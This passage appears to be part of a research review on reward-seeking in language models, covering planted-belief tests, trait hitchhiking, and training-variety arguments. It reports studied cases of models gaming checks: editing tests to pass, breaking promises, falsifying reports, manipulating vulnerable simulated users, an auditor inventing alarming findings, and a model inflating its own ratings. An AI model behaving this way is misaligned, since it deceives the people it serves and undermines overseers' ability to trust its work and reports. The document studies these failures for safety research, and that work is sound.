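The second party is needed because models generalise from one party's wishes to another's. In early trials without a second party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership supported the law and began writing comprehensions.

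The main experiment paired four parties in every combination: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law. It tested each pair on three style choices and in both directions of the conflict, which took 36 trained copies per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gaps in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoint, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. Of the four task sets that Højmark and colleagues examined most closely, two showed a clear increase and two gave mixed results.

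A second experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
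|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so believing that the grader rewards finishing didn't make it less honest. The opposite belief did change its behavior, making it keep its promise almost every time, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task done. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports, also produced a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

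### How far can the test be trusted?

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, having trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader when the two conflicted. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is possible because that version still favoured users more than the original model did.

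Another check used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding problems until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. This training raised the average grader gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. A shorter account of the same research, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, points out that a model can cheat out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without considering the grader. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the large gap in gpt-oss-120b suggests that it had learned more than a habit of editing them.

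The evidence for a trend during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in ways besides instilling the intended belief. The copies often failed to recall the planted facts while working, particularly in more complex settings, so a small gap may reflect only that failure.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues needed many rounds of adjustment to get reliable results, and warned that a null result on a new model would therefore be ambiguous. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that RLVR always has the effect seen in o3.

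Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, which Højmark and colleagues describe, provide evidence that doesn't depend on planted beliefs. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader during training tasks, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation had been helping it earn reward.

### A comparison with outcome devaluation

The planted-belief test resembles the devaluation test that psychologists use on rats. In both, the experimenter changes a fact that matters to the learner, gives no reward for acting on the new fact, and checks whether behaviour changes anyway. A learner that only repeats what worked before should not change its behaviour.

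This is only an analogy. Devaluation makes the outcome unwanted, whereas the documents leave the grader's approval as desirable as before and change which action earns it. The rats were also made ill away from the lever, while training on documents changes the same weights that produce the model's code. Devaluation also tests an action that the animal learned for reward, but nobody established that o3 had been rewarded for its choice of quotation marks.

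In a proper devaluation test, researchers would convince a model that the grader's approval no longer had any value, then check whether the model kept doing what training had rewarded. The table shows how three kinds of learner would respond to each test.

| What guides the model | Grader and users swap preferences | Grader's approval stops mattering |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | No change | No change |
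| Users' wishes | Follows users | No change |
| Reward-seeking | Follows the grader | Trained behaviour falls |

Unlike the devaluation test, swapping the preferences would tell all three apart. In the devaluation test, a model that serves users would appear to follow habits, just as a rat that pressed a lever for exercise would if the experimenter devalued only the food.

None of the experiments on neural networks described so far trained agents on ratio and interval schedules and then devalued the outcome. Perez and Dickinson simulated this test, and Bogacz simulated part of it, but their animal models had a habit system built in, so they can't show whether an ordinary learning algorithm would develop one. A simple Q-learning agent, being model-free, should keep pressing after devaluation on either schedule. A language model's behavior is harder to predict, since it can read that the outcome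 is worthless and may take this into account.

### Why a trait spreads

A model may acquire a tendency that its reward never mentions. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how this happens with an equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be a score for some trait in an answer, for example 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average of s over the model's answers. Let ω be the factor by which one training update multiplies an answer's probability. The new trait level is then the average of ωs, and since ω averages to 1,

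change in T = average of ωs − average of s = Cov(ω, s).

This is the Price equation for a trait that depends only on the answer. A trait measured inside the model needs a second term, because the update may change the trait's value for the same answer.

Suppose 20% of a model's answers are flattering, and flattering answers are right 70% of the time, compared with 45% for the rest, so half of all answers are right. If an update multiplies the probability of each right answer by 1.1 and each wrong one by 0.9, the share of flattering answers grows by a factor of 0.7 × 1.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.04, from 20% to 20.8%. This happens even though the grader checks only whether answers are right. Flattery grows if it occurs more often in right answers than in wrong ones, even if it doesn't help the model find the right answer.

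Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint about the answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. The proportion of correct hints varied between runs from 10% to 90%. When at least half the hints were correct, the models followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. With four options, guessing is right only 25% of the time, so a model that is weak at arithmetic would earn more reward by following such hints than by guessing. The sum of the estimated covariances over training closely matched the measured change.

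That match is to be expected, because the equation holds for any change in probabilities, whatever caused it. Computing ω also requires the model's probabilities after the update, so the equation exactly describes how a trait spreads but can't by itself predict which traits will spread.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

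A simple calculation shows why variety in training environments could matter. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either through a habit that works only there or through reward-seeking, which works everywhere. At first it uses the right habit in 1% of attempts and reward-seeking in 0.01%. The basic policy-gradient rule strengthens a strategy in proportion to how often the model already uses it. With a step size of 1, the number of updates a rare strategy needs to become common is therefore roughly 1 divided by its starting probability, which is 100 for a habit and 10,000 for reward-seeking.

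Each habit gains only from updates in its own environment, while reward-seeking gains from updates in every environment. With 10 environments, the habits become common after about 1,000 updates in total. The model then succeeds almost every time, which leaves little signal to strengthen anything else. With 200 environments, the habits would need 20,000 updates, so reward-seeking becomes common first, after 10,000. In this calculation, that happens once the number of environments exceeds 100, the ratio of a habit's starting probability to that of reward-seeking. If reward-seeking were ten times rarer at the start, it would need ten times as many environments.

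*Physics of RL*, a post on a toy model of the same question, reports a similar trade-off. Enough variety in training lets reward-seeking dominate, however rare it is at the start. When initial rarity and training variety are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary where reward-seeking begins to dominate is close to a straight line. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* emphasizes the "rich-get-richer" effect, by which training amplifies whatever a model already tends to do. On this view, developers could make reward-seeking less likely by making it rarer before reinforcement learning begins.

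The calculation's main weakness is the assumption that reward-seeking is the only strategy that works in every environment. Trying to do what the user asked also works in most environments and would benefit from varied training in the same way. Variety explains why a general strategy might beat a collection of habits, but which general strategy wins depends on how common each was at the start of training and how often the grader rewards something other than what the user asked for. The o3 results don't test the prediction, because they come from earlier and later stages of one run rather than from runs with more and less varied training.

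### When a model can influence the source of its reward

Some training setups let a model raise its reward by changing the judgment of whoever assigns it. In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave good feedback when manipulated. The models learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else, so the problem would be hard to detect from average behaviour across users.

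The same thing can happen when the judge is another model. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes training Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. Early versions rewarded the auditor either for how concerning its findings looked or for finding a behaviour that the researchers had planted. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

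Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and this method was harder to exploit. They also had to include models with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. When these models made up half of the training, the auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and almost never flagged a harmless model.

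Zhong (2026) removed the outside judge in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*. A small Qwen model answered questions, mostly about itself, then rated each answer from 0 to 9, and that rating was the answer's reward. The rating step earned reward only for giving a valid number, so training did not directly encourage higher ratings. Training could still favour answers that the model would rate highly, and in some runs the model found a shortcut. In one, it began describing its answers as a complete draft worth "a full Band 10/10".

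Most of the 60 runs led to other behaviours. All began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, yet some models came to claim human-like feelings, one sounded like a party loyalist and another produced strings of hyphenated words. This resembles the drift of a policy whose reward doesn't depend on its actions, where the behaviour that takes hold depends on chance early in training. But here the reward did depend on the answers, and each update could also change how the model rated the next ones. Zhong describes the work as a toy project and didn't test which parts of the setup mattered.

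In all three experiments, the models gained reward by influencing its source, but this doesn't show that they were pursuing reward. Praising one's own draft could be a habit that became more common because it happened to precede high ratings, as Turner's argument implies. Targeting only vulnerable users requires finer distinctions, but a habit can also depend on cues, as it does in rats that press a lever only when a signal is on. The researchers could have tested for the difference by changing what the models believed about their judges and checking whether the flattery, alarms or praise changed to match.
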